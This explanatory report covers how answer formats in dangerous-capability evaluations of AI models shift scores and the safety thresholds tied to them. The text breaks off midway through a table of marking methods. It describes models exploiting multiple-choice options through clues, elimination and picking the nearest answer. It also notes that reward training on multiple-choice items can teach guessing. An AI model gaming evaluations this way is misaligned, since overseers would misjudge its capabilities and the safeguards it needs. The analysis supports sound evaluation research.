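# How answer format changes measured AI capability and the safety thresholds built on it

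## What is tested, how answers are collected, and what a threshold is

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that might cause harm on a very large scale, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Developers run these tests during training and before release. They compare the results with thresholds, which are levels of ability set in advance in their safety frameworks. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards. Many of the tests are sets of written questions, and the same question can be asked with a list of answers to choose from or with a blank space for the answer. This choice changes the score, so it may also affect the decision about safeguards.

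Developers worry about what a model's knowledge of virology could help someone do, not about the knowledge in itself. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, describes the concern as how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, compared with the tools that actor already has. Evaluators call this difference uplift. It is a comparison between a person with a model and a similar person without one, and no question set measures it directly.

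Trials with people do measure it, but slowly and at great expense. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes controlled studies in which one group attempts a task with the model and another uses only ordinary resources such as internet search. It also describes red-team exercises, in which experts probe the model in live, adversarial sessions. Its third method is benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that software can usually run and mark. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Forum rates simulations of a whole attack path as the most realistic available method, but says that running one for every model may not be feasible.

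Question sets fill the gap because a developer can rerun them on every new version and compare the numbers. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* the company explains that it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it has built automated tests that keep pace and holds expert-led "deep dives" alongside them. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, counted what three developers reported in mid-2025. Automatically marked, closed-ended question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. (The counts behind those shares are small: ten tests, four and five.)

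Faster tests are less like real laboratory work. CSIS compares two findings. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In the other, a wet-lab trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-step work.

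A single assessment often combines these methods. In April 2026 SecureBio, which builds biosecurity tests, assessed pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with four question sets, two suites of computer tasks and about 22 hours of conversation led by three of its own PhD biologists. One of the computer tasks was to write working Python code for a liquid-handling robot. The model beat the human specialists on the question sets. On the suite that includes the robot task, it beat the median specialist but not other leading models.

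### One question, four formats

The formats are easiest to compare on a single item, which is one test question and its accepted answer. This harmless example is invented. A pupil stirs dried baker's yeast and sugar into a cup of water straight from the kettle. An hour later there is no foam. A second cup, made from the same packets with lukewarm water, foams well. Why did the first cup fail?

| Format | What the model sees after the story | What earns credit |
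|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Pick one: (a) the water killed the yeast; (b) the yeast was dead in the packet; (c) yeast cannot feed on sugar; (d) the cup stood in too much light | Picking (a) |
| Multiple response | Mark every correct statement: (1) heat killed the yeast in the first cup; (2) the second cup shows that the packet held live yeast; (3) more sugar would have rescued the first cup; (4) the foam contains carbon dioxide; (5) the first cup will foam once it cools | Marking 1, 2 and 4 and leaving 3 and 5 blank; anything else scores zero |
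| Short open-ended answer | No options | Any wording that means "the water was hot enough to kill the yeast" |
| Rubric-marked long answer | No options; the model must explain the failure and say how the pupil could check the explanation | Naming heat as the cause, using the second cup to clear the packet of blame, proposing a repeat in which only the temperature changes, and not recommending more sugar |

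Blind guessing scores 25% on the multiple-choice version and about 3% on the multiple-response version (one chance in 32, because there are five yes-or-no marks). Real multiple-response tests are much like the yeast example. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer of the model Beam gave it virology questions with four to ten statements each and awarded credit only for an exact match.

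Open-ended answers need a marker to decide whether an answer such as "it was too hot" is close enough to the correct one. The marker is often an autograder, a language model that compares the answer with a reference answer or with a rubric, which lists the points an answer must contain. SecureBio's rubrics for World Class Bio, a set of 96 questions on rare specialist knowledge, also list points the answer must not contain. A model that explained the yeast correctly but then gave bad advice would lose credit under such a rubric, but not in multiple choice, where it has no chance to give advice.

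Cloze scoring is a hybrid method. The tester has a list of candidate answers but never shows it to the model. Software calculates the probability the model assigns to each candidate separately, and the most probable one counts as the answer.

A closed test, which prints the answer options, can be harder than an open one. SecureBio can pose the laboratory troubleshooting questions in its Virology Capabilities Test as multiple choice, as multiple response or as open questions with a rubric. Ho and Berg report that multiple response was harder for models than either of the other formats, and that SecureBio recommends it. From here on, the format gap is a model's multiple-choice score minus its open-ended score on the same items, and multiple response is treated separately.

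### A new format or a new test

The phrase "on the same items" matters in that definition because developers change their tests in two ways, and people often discuss both as a move from multiple choice to open-ended questions. A developer can keep the items and remove the options. OpenAI did roughly this when it made its own open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory protocols. Or a developer can replace the test with one that has different items written by other people and happens to be open-ended.

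Switching to a different test can change scores a lot for reasons unrelated to format. Ivanov, who built a protocol test called BioLP-bench, gave an example in the discussion under *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a 2024 essay on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) testing. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ProtocolQA (53% versus 48%), but more than twice as high on BioLP-bench (17% versus 7.1%).

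It is impossible to tell from those numbers how much of the drop is due to format, because the items changed too. Specialists also scored lower on BioLP-bench, at an estimated 38%, compared with about 79% on ProtocolQA, where they could use Google. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 81% on ProtocolQA and 36% on BioLP-bench, so its raw score more than halved while its standing relative to specialists hardly changed. The comparison with specialists is also uncertain, because Ivanov recruited graduate students and the ProtocolQA team used PhD-level scientists. Only a study that gives the same model the same items in both formats can isolate the effect of format.

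### From an item to a safeguard

Each question is usually scored one or zero, but sometimes a fraction when its rubric has several points. The test score is the average over all questions, and careful testers also average over repeated runs. SecureBio ran the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test at least ten times per model, and GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%.

Someone also has to choose the pass mark, the score at which the developer counts the test as passed. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, another 2024 essay, describes an early OpenAI study in which people wrote answers to biological-threat tasks. A score of 8 out of 10 from an expert counted as a sign of increased concern, though the study's authors admitted that the number was fairly arbitrary.

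A more defensible choice is an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same items, whether as a median, a percentile or a consensus answer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-fields. SecureBio collected that figure in the multiple-response format, where one wrong mark makes the whole item wrong, so it is not a measure of how much virology they know. It would presumably have been higher in a more lenient format.

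Baselines are also imprecise, because specialists often answer only a subset of the questions, as both SecureBio and the Beam report acknowledge. SecureBio places GPT-5.5 in the 100th percentile of specialists on World Class Bio, apart from one person who outscored it after answering two questions.

The pass mark stands in for the capability threshold, the level of real ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. Developers state that threshold in words. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* found near-agreement among the Forum's members in May 2025 on one for biology: whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. This threshold doesn't specify a test score, and the Forum acknowledges that developers must use their judgement to decide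 what "significantly" means.

The weakest step is converting a threshold's wording into a test score. The Frontier Model Forum says that deciding what level of performance really lowers barriers is among the hardest parts of an assessment. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends setting the pass mark below the score that matches the threshold, as a safety buffer in case testers have not drawn out everything the model can do. It also suggests that developers who cannot match the threshold to a score should at least set a lower score that triggers a reassessment.

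Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the critical capability level. *BioTIER* (2026) notes that Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for CBRN risks but not the critical capability level. Google DeepMind added precautionary safeguards anyway. The Frontier Model Forum advises against using any single test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The purpose of the tests and thresholds is to determine what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* names alignment training, sandboxing (confining the model to an isolated computing environment), blocking and monitoring as safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face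 breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

### Ruling out and ruling in

A pass mark can support two different claims about a dangerous ability. In a rule-out test, a low score is evidence that the model lacks the ability, while in a rule-in test, a high score is evidence that the model has it.

*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* argues that a rule-out test works only if it is clearly easier than the real threat and the model clearly fails it. The essay checks o1-preview against both conditions. ProtocolQA was plausibly easy enough, partly because it was multiple choice, but the model did about as well as specialists, so it did not clearly fail. The model appeared to fall short on Cloning Scenarios, a set of puzzles about assembling DNA, where it scored 39.4% against 60% for specialists. But those puzzles were meant for professional research and may be harder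 than some of the work an attacker would need, so a model could fail them and still help a novice.

Most question sets can only rule out a dangerous capability. "If models perform poorly on these benchmarks, that's a good sign," Ho and Berg write, but they consider a good performance highly ambiguous. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that success on a task proves the capability and failure proves much less. Both claims are right because they concern different capabilities. A model that diagnoses the dead yeast has shown that it can diagnose dead yeast. This doesn't show whether it could coach a beginner through a month of laboratory work, which is the kind of ability a capability threshold describes.

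Proving that a dangerous capability is absent also takes more data than developers usually collect. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester runs a series of independent trials and checks whether the successes are few enough to reject a true success rate at or above a chosen safety limit. By the standard calculation, rejecting a rate of 10% or more at the usual 5% significance level takes 29 trials without a success, and rejecting a rate of 1% or more takes 299.

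A rule-in test has to resemble the threat itself. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes a hypothetical gold standard, a large randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have AI mentors and half would have only the internet, and each participant would get $50,000 and perhaps three months. Such a trial would go well beyond anything companies had announced at the time.

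Developers act on caution in the wide range of cases between these two kinds of evidence. Anthropic switched on its "ASL-3" protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because, after testing, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology without definitive evidence that the model had crossed the line. On August 7, 2026, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1 that the model met that level.

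Suppose a developer has a multiple-choice biology test with a pass mark of 60%, and its latest model scores 66%. When the developer removes the options but keeps every question, the same model scores 48%. The model's knowledge of biology has not changed, but its score is now below the mark, so a test that could not rule out danger appears to do so. What the 60% mark means in the new format depends on where it came from. If it was the score of specialists, new specialists can take the open-ended version to provide a new mark. If someone chose it because it looked about right, the developer has no basis for calculating a new one.

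## How answer options raise a score

If a model's score falls from 66% to 48% when the answer options are removed, its developer needs to know where the 18 points came from. A model that doesn't know the answer can benefit from the options in three ways. It can guess at random and happen to be right. It can find a clue in the options themselves, such as one being much longer than the rest. Or it can check each option against the question and keep the one that fits, which is often easier than producing an answer without options. Only the gain from random guessing can be calculated in advance.

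### Blind guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the items and always gets those right. On the remaining share, 1 − k, it succeeds at some rate g. Its score is the sum of the two parts:

observed score = k + (1 − k)g

A model that knows 60% of the items has to guess on the other 40%. With four options and no clues, its chance of guessing right, g, is 25%, so guessing adds a quarter of 40%, or 10 points, to its score. If clues let the model rule out two of the four options every time, g rises to 50% and guessing adds 20 points, although the model still knows only 60% of the items.

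| How the model answers the 40% it does not know | g | Observed score |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guess among four options | 25% | 70% |
| Blind guess among ten options | 10% | 64% |
| Guess between two options after clues remove the other two | 50% | 80% |
| Blind guess at a five-statement multiple-response item | about 3% | about 61% |

In the last row, five yes-or-no marks allow 32 possible answers. If guesses are made on the assumption that at least one statement is true, they exclude the answer with "no" for all five, so a blind guess has one chance in 31 of being correct. The chance is one in 15 with four statements and one in 1,023 with ten.

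If the open-ended score of 48% is what the model knows, blind guessing among four options should add a quarter of the other 52%, or 13 of the developer's 18 points. The other 5 points, which took the score from 61% to 66%, came from clues or from working backwards, unless the marker wrongly rejected some open-ended answers. The model was right on about 35% of the items it did not know.

Guessing also helps weak models more than strong ones, because weak models have more items to guess. With four options, guessing adds 20 points to the score of a model that knows 20% of the items, but only 2.5 points to the score of one that knows 90%. A 70-point gap in knowledge therefore becomes a 52.5-point gap in scores.

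This analysis simplifies by treating knowledge as all or nothing. Someone who can't name the right answer but knows that one of the four options is wrong has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. The formula counts that partial knowledge as part of g, along with luck.

### Clues in the options

To find out whether the options contain clues, testers delete the question and ask the model to pick an answer anyway. The model's score on this test, called the options-only score, should be close to 25% if there are four options and nothing in them points to the answer. Researchers have run the same check on hazardous-biology questions.

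Question writers give answers away in familiar ways. They add qualifications to make the correct option indisputable, which often makes it the longest. They put words like "always" and "never" into the wrong options. They also write three wrong options of one kind and a correct one of another.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gives an example of a model picking the odd one out. A school science question asks which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine as the only object that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, a correct answer that does belong in a kitchen, the model wrongly picked the glass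 bottle.

Balepur and colleagues ran 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). Every model beat chance when shown only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC this way. On the two easier benchmarks, the models did far better when they also saw the question, so clues in the options can't explain most of their scores. On SuperGPQA, some models' scores with and without the question were close when they answered without reasoning first, but the difference grew when they were allowed to reason.

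It would be easy to conclude that a high options-only score means a bad test. The same researchers read 180 of the models' written reasoning traces on ARC and found that this is often wrong. Some traces did rely on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models used knowledge. They rejected options that were false in themselves, or they guessed the missing question and answered that. When a trace tried to reconstruct the question and the model then picked the right option, the reconstruction matched the real question 83% of the time. When the model picked a wrong option, it matched 9% of the time. (Written reasoning may not show how a model really reached its answer. These traces passed three standard checks, and the researchers treat them as soft evidence.)

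A reader could approach the yeast question in the same way. Someone who saw its four options but not the story could guess that some yeast failed to grow. Anyone who has baked bread can rule out the option that yeast cannot feed on sugar. Ruling it out improves the guess and takes real knowledge of yeast, but much less than answering the open question does.

*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, reports results that fit this. Models scored much higher on items that they could also answer from the options alone. On items that the toolkit flagged as containing a shortcut, their accuracy was the same or slightly lower. An options-only score is therefore not an estimate of g, because it includes many items that the model would have answered correctly without help from the options.

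A harsher test of how much information the options contain is to train a model to predict the correct one from the options alone. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model trained this way scored 87% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with four possible endings to each passage. It scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version built by other researchers, on which models had done worse when simply prompted without the question. On SuperGPQA, where chance is 10%, it scored 34%. By the guessing formula, a model would get that score if clues settled about 27% of the items and it guessed the rest.

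These figures overstate how much an ordinary model gains from answer options. The trained model had been trained on option sets with known answers, and a model in a safety test normally hasn't been, unless similar questions were in its training data. But the figures show that cleaning a benchmark proves little, since GoldenSwag looked cleaner by one method and worse by another.

The same problem appears when a new model takes an old test. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports options-only scores on 400 legal questions that had already passed a screen against this kind of guessing. DeepSeek R1 scored 23.1%, no better than chance, while GPT-5.6 scored 52.4%. A developer that checked its questions against last year's model would need to check them again. BenchMarker uses a majority vote of three models because a single model's labels for which items contain shortcuts are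 noisy.

### Working backwards from the options

The third way of gaining points is to check each option against the question instead of working out the answer. An options-only test can't detect this, because it leaves out the question. Suppose a test asks for a whole number x such that x³ − 4x = 105. Someone who has forgotten how to solve cubic equations may be stuck, but if the options are 3, 4, 5 and 6, they can put each number into the equation and see that 5 works.

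Answer options also help on questions without numbers, because test-takers can eliminate the wrong ones. In the yeast story, the second cup came from the same packets and foamed well, so the yeast was alive in the packet and could feed on sugar. The story doesn't mention light. A test-taker can therefore rule out three options and choose "the water killed the yeast" without thinking of heat. In an open-ended test, they would have to come up with that idea themselves.

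*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) measured the combined effect on questions about current events. The researchers gave six models 150 questions drawn from a single day, once with five options and once with none, which yielded 850 usable pairs of answers. GPT-5 scored about 15% lower without the options. Blind guessing among five options could add 15 points only for a model that knew at most a quarter of the answers. The study counts GPT-5 among the models that were good at retrieving news, so guessing is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The researchers point to elimination and to recognition being easier than recall.

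A cruder way for a model to use the options is to make a faulty calculation, reach a result that isn't listed, and pick the closest option. Zhang and Nguyen, in *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks*, saw models do this on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In one case a model derived the wrong product for a chemical reaction but still got the question right, because the question asked about oxygen atoms and the wrong product happened to give the right count.

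They also rescored 21 models, counting an answer as correct only if the explanation was correct too. Scores fell by 10 to 26 points on GPQA and by 9 to 45 points on 500 questions about Amazon's cloud services.

Those drops overstate the share of answers that models reached by luck or by elimination. To pass, an explanation also had to justify rejecting every wrong option, and a model can know an answer without being able to do that. The choice of judge may also have affected the results. Claude Sonnet 4 marked the explanations on GPQA, and the four models with the smallest drops there were all versions of Claude Sonnet. They may have been the best of the models tested, many of which were older, but marks from a judge in the same family can't rule out bias.

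### The Test Exploiters study

*Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* tries to measure each of these effects separately. It appeared as a preprint in 2025, and a revised version followed in 2026 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The researchers tested 27 language models on 15 question-answering benchmarks. The models ranged from small open ones such as Qwen-2.5 7B, which has seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to OpenAI's o3. Some benchmarks, such as MMLU, were already multiple choice. Others, such as the school mathematics set GSM8K, had no options, so the researchers used generated ones. They also filtered out MMLU questions that make no sense without options, such as those that begin "Which of the following".

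The design varies what the model sees and when it is allowed to reason.

| Format | What happens | What the score includes |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | The model sees the question, reasons and writes an answer | Ability without any help from options |
| Ordinary multiple choice | The model sees the question and options together, reasons and picks | Ability, luck, clues and working backwards |
| Reasoning first | The model reasons about the question alone, then sees the options and picks at once | Ability and some luck, with little chance to work backwards |
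| Options only | The model sees the options without the question, reasons and picks | Luck and clues |
| Options only, with "none of the above" | As above, but "none of the above" is one of the options and is correct a quarter of the time | Luck and whatever clues remain when the correct answer may be missing |

In the preprint, every model above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on ordinary multiple choice than on the open-ended version. The gap was even larger for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Luck did not explain the gap, because nearly every model still did better with the options in view after the researchers added to its open-ended score what blind guessing would have earned on the questions it missed. With four options, this adjustment raises a score of 50% to 62.5%.

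The gap also depends on how much room a model's open-ended score leaves for improvement. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so their gaps mostly reflect how poorly they did without them. o3 scored 77.34% on the open-ended version, so options could add less than 23 points. The researchers say this makes it hard to tell how much o3 relies on options. Software extracted each open-ended answer and matched it to the accepted one, so marking errors could account for part of any gap.

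To isolate working backwards, the preprint compares how much the question is worth to a model in two situations. Suppose (with invented figures) that a model scores 90% on ordinary multiple choice and 40% from the options alone. Seeing the question is worth 50 points to it. Suppose it scores 65% when it has to reason before the options appear, where blind guessing would give 25%. There the question is worth only 40 points. The 10 points in between are the benefit of having the question and the options together. With n options, the calculation is:

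(multiple choice − options only) − (reasoning first − 1/n)

For the third score, the researchers counted an item as correct if the model got it right either in its own words or when it picked an option afterwards. A model that first answered correctly and then chose the wrong letter therefore kept its credit. They calculated this score for the non-reasoning models and for the Qwen3 models, whose reasoning they could switch off for the final pick. The result was positive for all but one model.

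Picking the nearest option explained about 23% of the items that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without them. For two small Gemma models from Google, it explained more than 80%. The reasoning models were presumably doing something closer to ruling out wrong options.

The "none of the above" control shows that the clues depend largely on the correct answer being on the list. In the ordinary options-only format, reasoning models beat the others by 12.63 points. When "none of the above" could be correct, their lead shrank to 5.29 points, partly because they chose it 55.82% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time. Their written reasoning often treated the item as a trick question.

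The control gave a different result when the models were also given the question. DeepSeek R1 (70B) rarely chose "none of the above" when the correct answer was available. But when the correct answer was missing, it chose "none of the above" only 58% of the time and otherwise picked one of the wrong options. An open-ended test has no options to choose from, so the same lack of knowledge would result in a wrong answer.

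Adding more options and harder wrong answers did not reliably solve the problem either. MMLU-Pro is a version of MMLU with up to ten options instead of four and wrong answers meant to be more tempting. After the researchers adjusted for the different scores expected from guessing, most models gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's. But reasoning models still gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than other models gained from MMLU's.

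The ICML version keeps the 27 models, the 15 benchmarks and the main conclusions. It adds the finding that the wrong option a language model picks often gives a misleading picture of its mistake, although teachers often use a pupil's wrong choice to work out what the pupil misunderstood. For example, a model that calculates 7.2 and picks 8 because it is the nearest option has not made the error that option 8 was meant to detect.

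The evidence that reasoning itself raises options-only scores is less clear than the study's title suggests. In the study's options-only tests, the weakest reasoning model beat the strongest non-reasoning model, but these models differ in much more than whether they reason. When Balepur and colleagues tested each model with and without reasoning, reasoning raised the options-only score in only 15 of 36 cases. Longer reasoning barely helped GPT-5 Mini. In the study of legal questions, DeepSeek R1 wrote more than 1,300 tokens (word fragments) of output per item and still scored at chance.

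Training may explain more than reasoning during the test does. Reasoning models are commonly trained with software that checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues warn that when the practice questions are multiple choice, a model can earn rewards by guessing or by simple elimination. A model trained like that would have learned both to reason and to take multiple-choice tests. Nobody has shown that this happened to the models in the Test Exploiters study, but it would account for the difference between the two kinds of comparison.

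### When options lower a score

Options can also lower a model's score, most simply when a wrong option is more attractive than the right one. Some non-reasoning models in the Test Exploiters preprint scored below chance when shown only the options, mostly on benchmarks that originally had none. Something in the generated options drew these models towards wrong answers. If strong wrong options on a four-option test cut a model's rate of correct guesses from 25% to 10%, a model that knows 60% of the items scores 64% instead of 70%.

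Attractive wrong options can also make a model miss questions it would answer correctly without options. If a model that scores 60% without options misses one in ten of those questions, it keeps 54 of its 60 points and earns another 4 by guessing, so its score falls to 58%.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models improved substantially on the HiToM test when the answer options were removed. The test uses stories in which the model must track what one character believes about another character's beliefs. When the options were present, reasoning models tended to stop following the story step by step and search for reasons why each option might be right. But Qwen3-8B, answering without reasoning, fell from 55.7% to 51.0% when the options were removed.

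Test Exploiters found the opposite, with reasoning models gaining the most from options. The type of question probably matters. A HiToM story contains everything needed to answer the question, so a model that reasons carefully can answer without options, and adding them can only distract it. When a question requires a fact the model only partly remembers, the options may supply what is missing.

Small models do especially badly when they may mark more than one option. *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of choosing the best explanation for a set of observations, compared a format that required exactly one choice with a format that allowed several. Every model scored lower when it could mark several. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters lost 4 points, one with 4 billion lost 7 and one with 2 billion lost 28. The paper suggests that a single choice only requires a model to rank the options,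 while multiple selection requires it to judge each one separately, which small models do less reliably.

The same demand makes strict multiple-response tests hard for any model. If a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all five statements right only 59% of the time. The score is low partly because the format removes lucky guesses and partly because the marking is all-or-nothing. A developer that switches from multiple choice to multiple response changes both the guessing odds and the marking rule.

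### Why correcting for guessing is not enough

Exam boards have long had a remedy for guessing, which is to run the formula in reverse. If g is the chance score, then

k = (observed score − g) / (1 − g)

For an observed score of 70% with four options, the correction gives (70 − 25) / 75 = 60%, which is correct for the model in the first row of the table above. But the correction assumes that the model guesses blindly on every item it doesn't know. If clues raise the real g to 50%, the model scores 80% and the correction gives 73%, which is 13 points too high. If strong wrong options lower the real g to 10%, the model scores 64% and the correction gives 52%, which is 8 points too low.

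Replacing the chance score with the model's own options-only score doesn't fix this. The options-only score misses the gains from working backwards from the options, because the model can't do that without seeing the question. It also includes items the model answered from real knowledge of the subject, so subtracting it can remove credit for ability as well as for using clues. The formula requires the success rate on only the items the model doesn't know, and a multiple-choice test doesn't directly show which those are.

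### What multiple choice still does well

Multiple choice is still useful despite these problems. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, argue for replacing it with formats in which models construct and explain their answers, but they accept that multiple choice is popular because it is simple and resembles the way people are tested. Marking is also exact, because software compares one letter with another. Zhang and Nguyen needed a second language model to read the explanations, and they took a majority vote over three runs on each one. Those runs cost money, and the second model can make grading errors that comparing letters avoids.

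Zhang and Nguyen still defend multiple choice for technical subjects. Well-made wrong options can confuse a test-taker in ways that an open question doesn't, so they test whether a model can tell a correct statement from a plausible mistake. That skill is also useful in a laboratory, although someone whose experiment has failed seldom has a list of possible causes to choose from.

Test Exploiters provides the strongest defence of multiple-choice testing. It found that multiple-choice scores remained a good proxy for open-ended performance as long as the models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. A developer could therefore keep its items and exact marking, but show the options later. This removes most of the opportunity to work backwards from the options. Models would still guess some answers correctly, but the developer can estimate how many with the guessing formula.

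The procedure only works if the model picks an option without reasoning again. The researchers could ensure this with Qwen3 by turning its reasoning off. Reasoning models that could reason again after seeing the options used that reasoning to revise their answers. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* notes that users can't turn off GPT-5.6's reasoning on Amazon's cloud service. An outside tester with that kind of access can control when the options appear but can't stop the model from reasoning again afterward.

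## How an open-ended answer is marked right or wrong

A developer can remove the answer options so that a model can't use them. The developer then has to make sure each question can be answered without the list, and a person or a program has to decide whether each freely worded reply is correct. The way either task is done can change the score even if the model's ability stays the same.

### Removing the options

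The yeast question converts easily because "Why did the first cup fail?" makes sense without the answer options. The correct option, "the water killed the yeast", becomes the reference answer. If the question had been "Which of the following explains the failure?", the developer would have to reword it. Rewording wouldn't fix "Which of the following statements about yeast is true?", because countless true statements would answer it.

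*Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* removed questions whose wording refers to a list or that didn't end in a full stop or question mark, such as "While training the rats, the trainers have to be". These filters kept 62.81% of the Open-LLM suite, a collection of existing benchmarks whose makers had already tried to remove questions unsuited to open answers. MMLU-Pro shrank from 12,032 questions to 7,130. The researchers accept that they probably lost some usable questions. The filters also let through questions that software couldn't mark, such as a legal question that asked for both a choice of law and a reason, so the researchers ran their marking program on the accepted answers and left out of the open-ended test any question whose accepted answer it couldn't process.

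In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a language model to help decide which questions still worked without answer options. They kept only 48.9% of a sample of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and 44.1% of 900 questions from MMMU, a college-level test with images. One rejected question, about what Georges Seurat wanted to achieve with his "Divisionist" paintings, has several reasonable answers.

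Filtering also changes the kinds of questions in a test. Human annotators removed more than half of the questions when they filtered MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA) for *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. The remaining questions leaned towards science and mathematics, where a question more often has a single right answer. A biology test converted this way would probably keep its questions about facts and calculations and lose many of those about judgement.

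Dropping items that can't be answered without their options can distort the format gap, even if the marking is perfect. Suppose a model gets 132 of 200 multiple-choice items right (66%), including 64 of the 80 that the developer then drops (80%). It got 68 of the remaining 120 right (57%). If it scores 48% on the open-ended version of those 120, the format gap is about 9 points. Comparing 48% with the original 66% would give a gap of 18 points.

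A developer can keep more items by rewriting them. Liu and colleagues built a framework called ReVeL that sorts questions into four types and rewrites each type differently:

- A question with a numerical answer states the units and the order in which to give the numbers.
- A question with a short verbal answer gets a key of accepted synonyms. For the maker of a car in a picture, the key accepts "BMW", "Bayerische Motoren Werke" or "BMW AG".
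- A question with a longer answer becomes more specific. "Goya created this work while" turns into a question about which professional position he held at the time.
- A question that depends on its options becomes a list of statements, and the model marks each one true or false.

The true-or-false type isn't open-ended, because the model still sees every option. It is closer to multiple response. This type makes up about a fifth of the items rewritten from MMLU-Pro and half of those from EMMA, a test of scientific reasoning with images.

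Rewriting the questions lowered scores much more than just removing their options did. On the MMLU-Pro questions that made sense without options, removing them lowered GPT-4.1's score from 81.0% to 78.7%. On the rewritten MMLU-Pro sample, its score fell from 81.2% to 67.1%. Liu and colleagues treat the larger drop as a sign that multiple choice inflates scores. Some of it probably comes from the rewriting, since the rewritten sample includes the questions that rely most on their options, and a list of ten true-or-false statements is hard to get entirely right.

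A developer writing a new test can avoid these losses by starting with open-ended items and adding options later. Liu and colleagues did this with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, by giving each question five plausible wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 49% to 77%. Blind guessing on the questions it missed would have raised its score only to 57.5%. This conversion keeps every item, but the new wrong options may contain clues to the right answer.

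### Four ways to mark a reply

The cheapest method is exact match, in which a program compares the reply with the accepted answer. The program needs rules for harmless differences. In the Test Exploiters study, the program rounded the accepted number to as many significant figures as the model had given. If the accepted answer were 7.24, a reply of 7.2 would pass and a reply of 7.243 would fail. The program also accepted equivalent algebraic expressions. Such rules work well for numbers and names, but not for explanations that can be worded in many ways. If the accepted answer is "the water killed the yeast", the program will reject "it got scalded" even though the meaning is the same.

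An autograder can handle differences in wording. In a method called answer matching, it compares the reply with a reference answer. This is usually easier than deciding whether the reply is true, as a language model must do without a reference answer.

Longer answers can be partly right, so they need a rubric, which either a person or an autograder can apply. Testers judge the other marking methods against expert marking. A specialist can recognise a good answer that the question's author didn't think of, but specialists are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree.

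*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* compares several of these methods. The researchers first used competition problems from the MATH benchmark, where a program can reliably check the answers. They gave the hardest problems to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and measured how well each method agreed with the program about which problems the model had solved. Their measure was Scott's π, which removes the agreement that two markers would reach by luck:

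π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two markers who each pass half of the replies would agree half the time by chance. If they agree 90% of the time, π is 0.8.

| Method | π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by a Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 judging without a reference answer | 0.72 |
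| The tested model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

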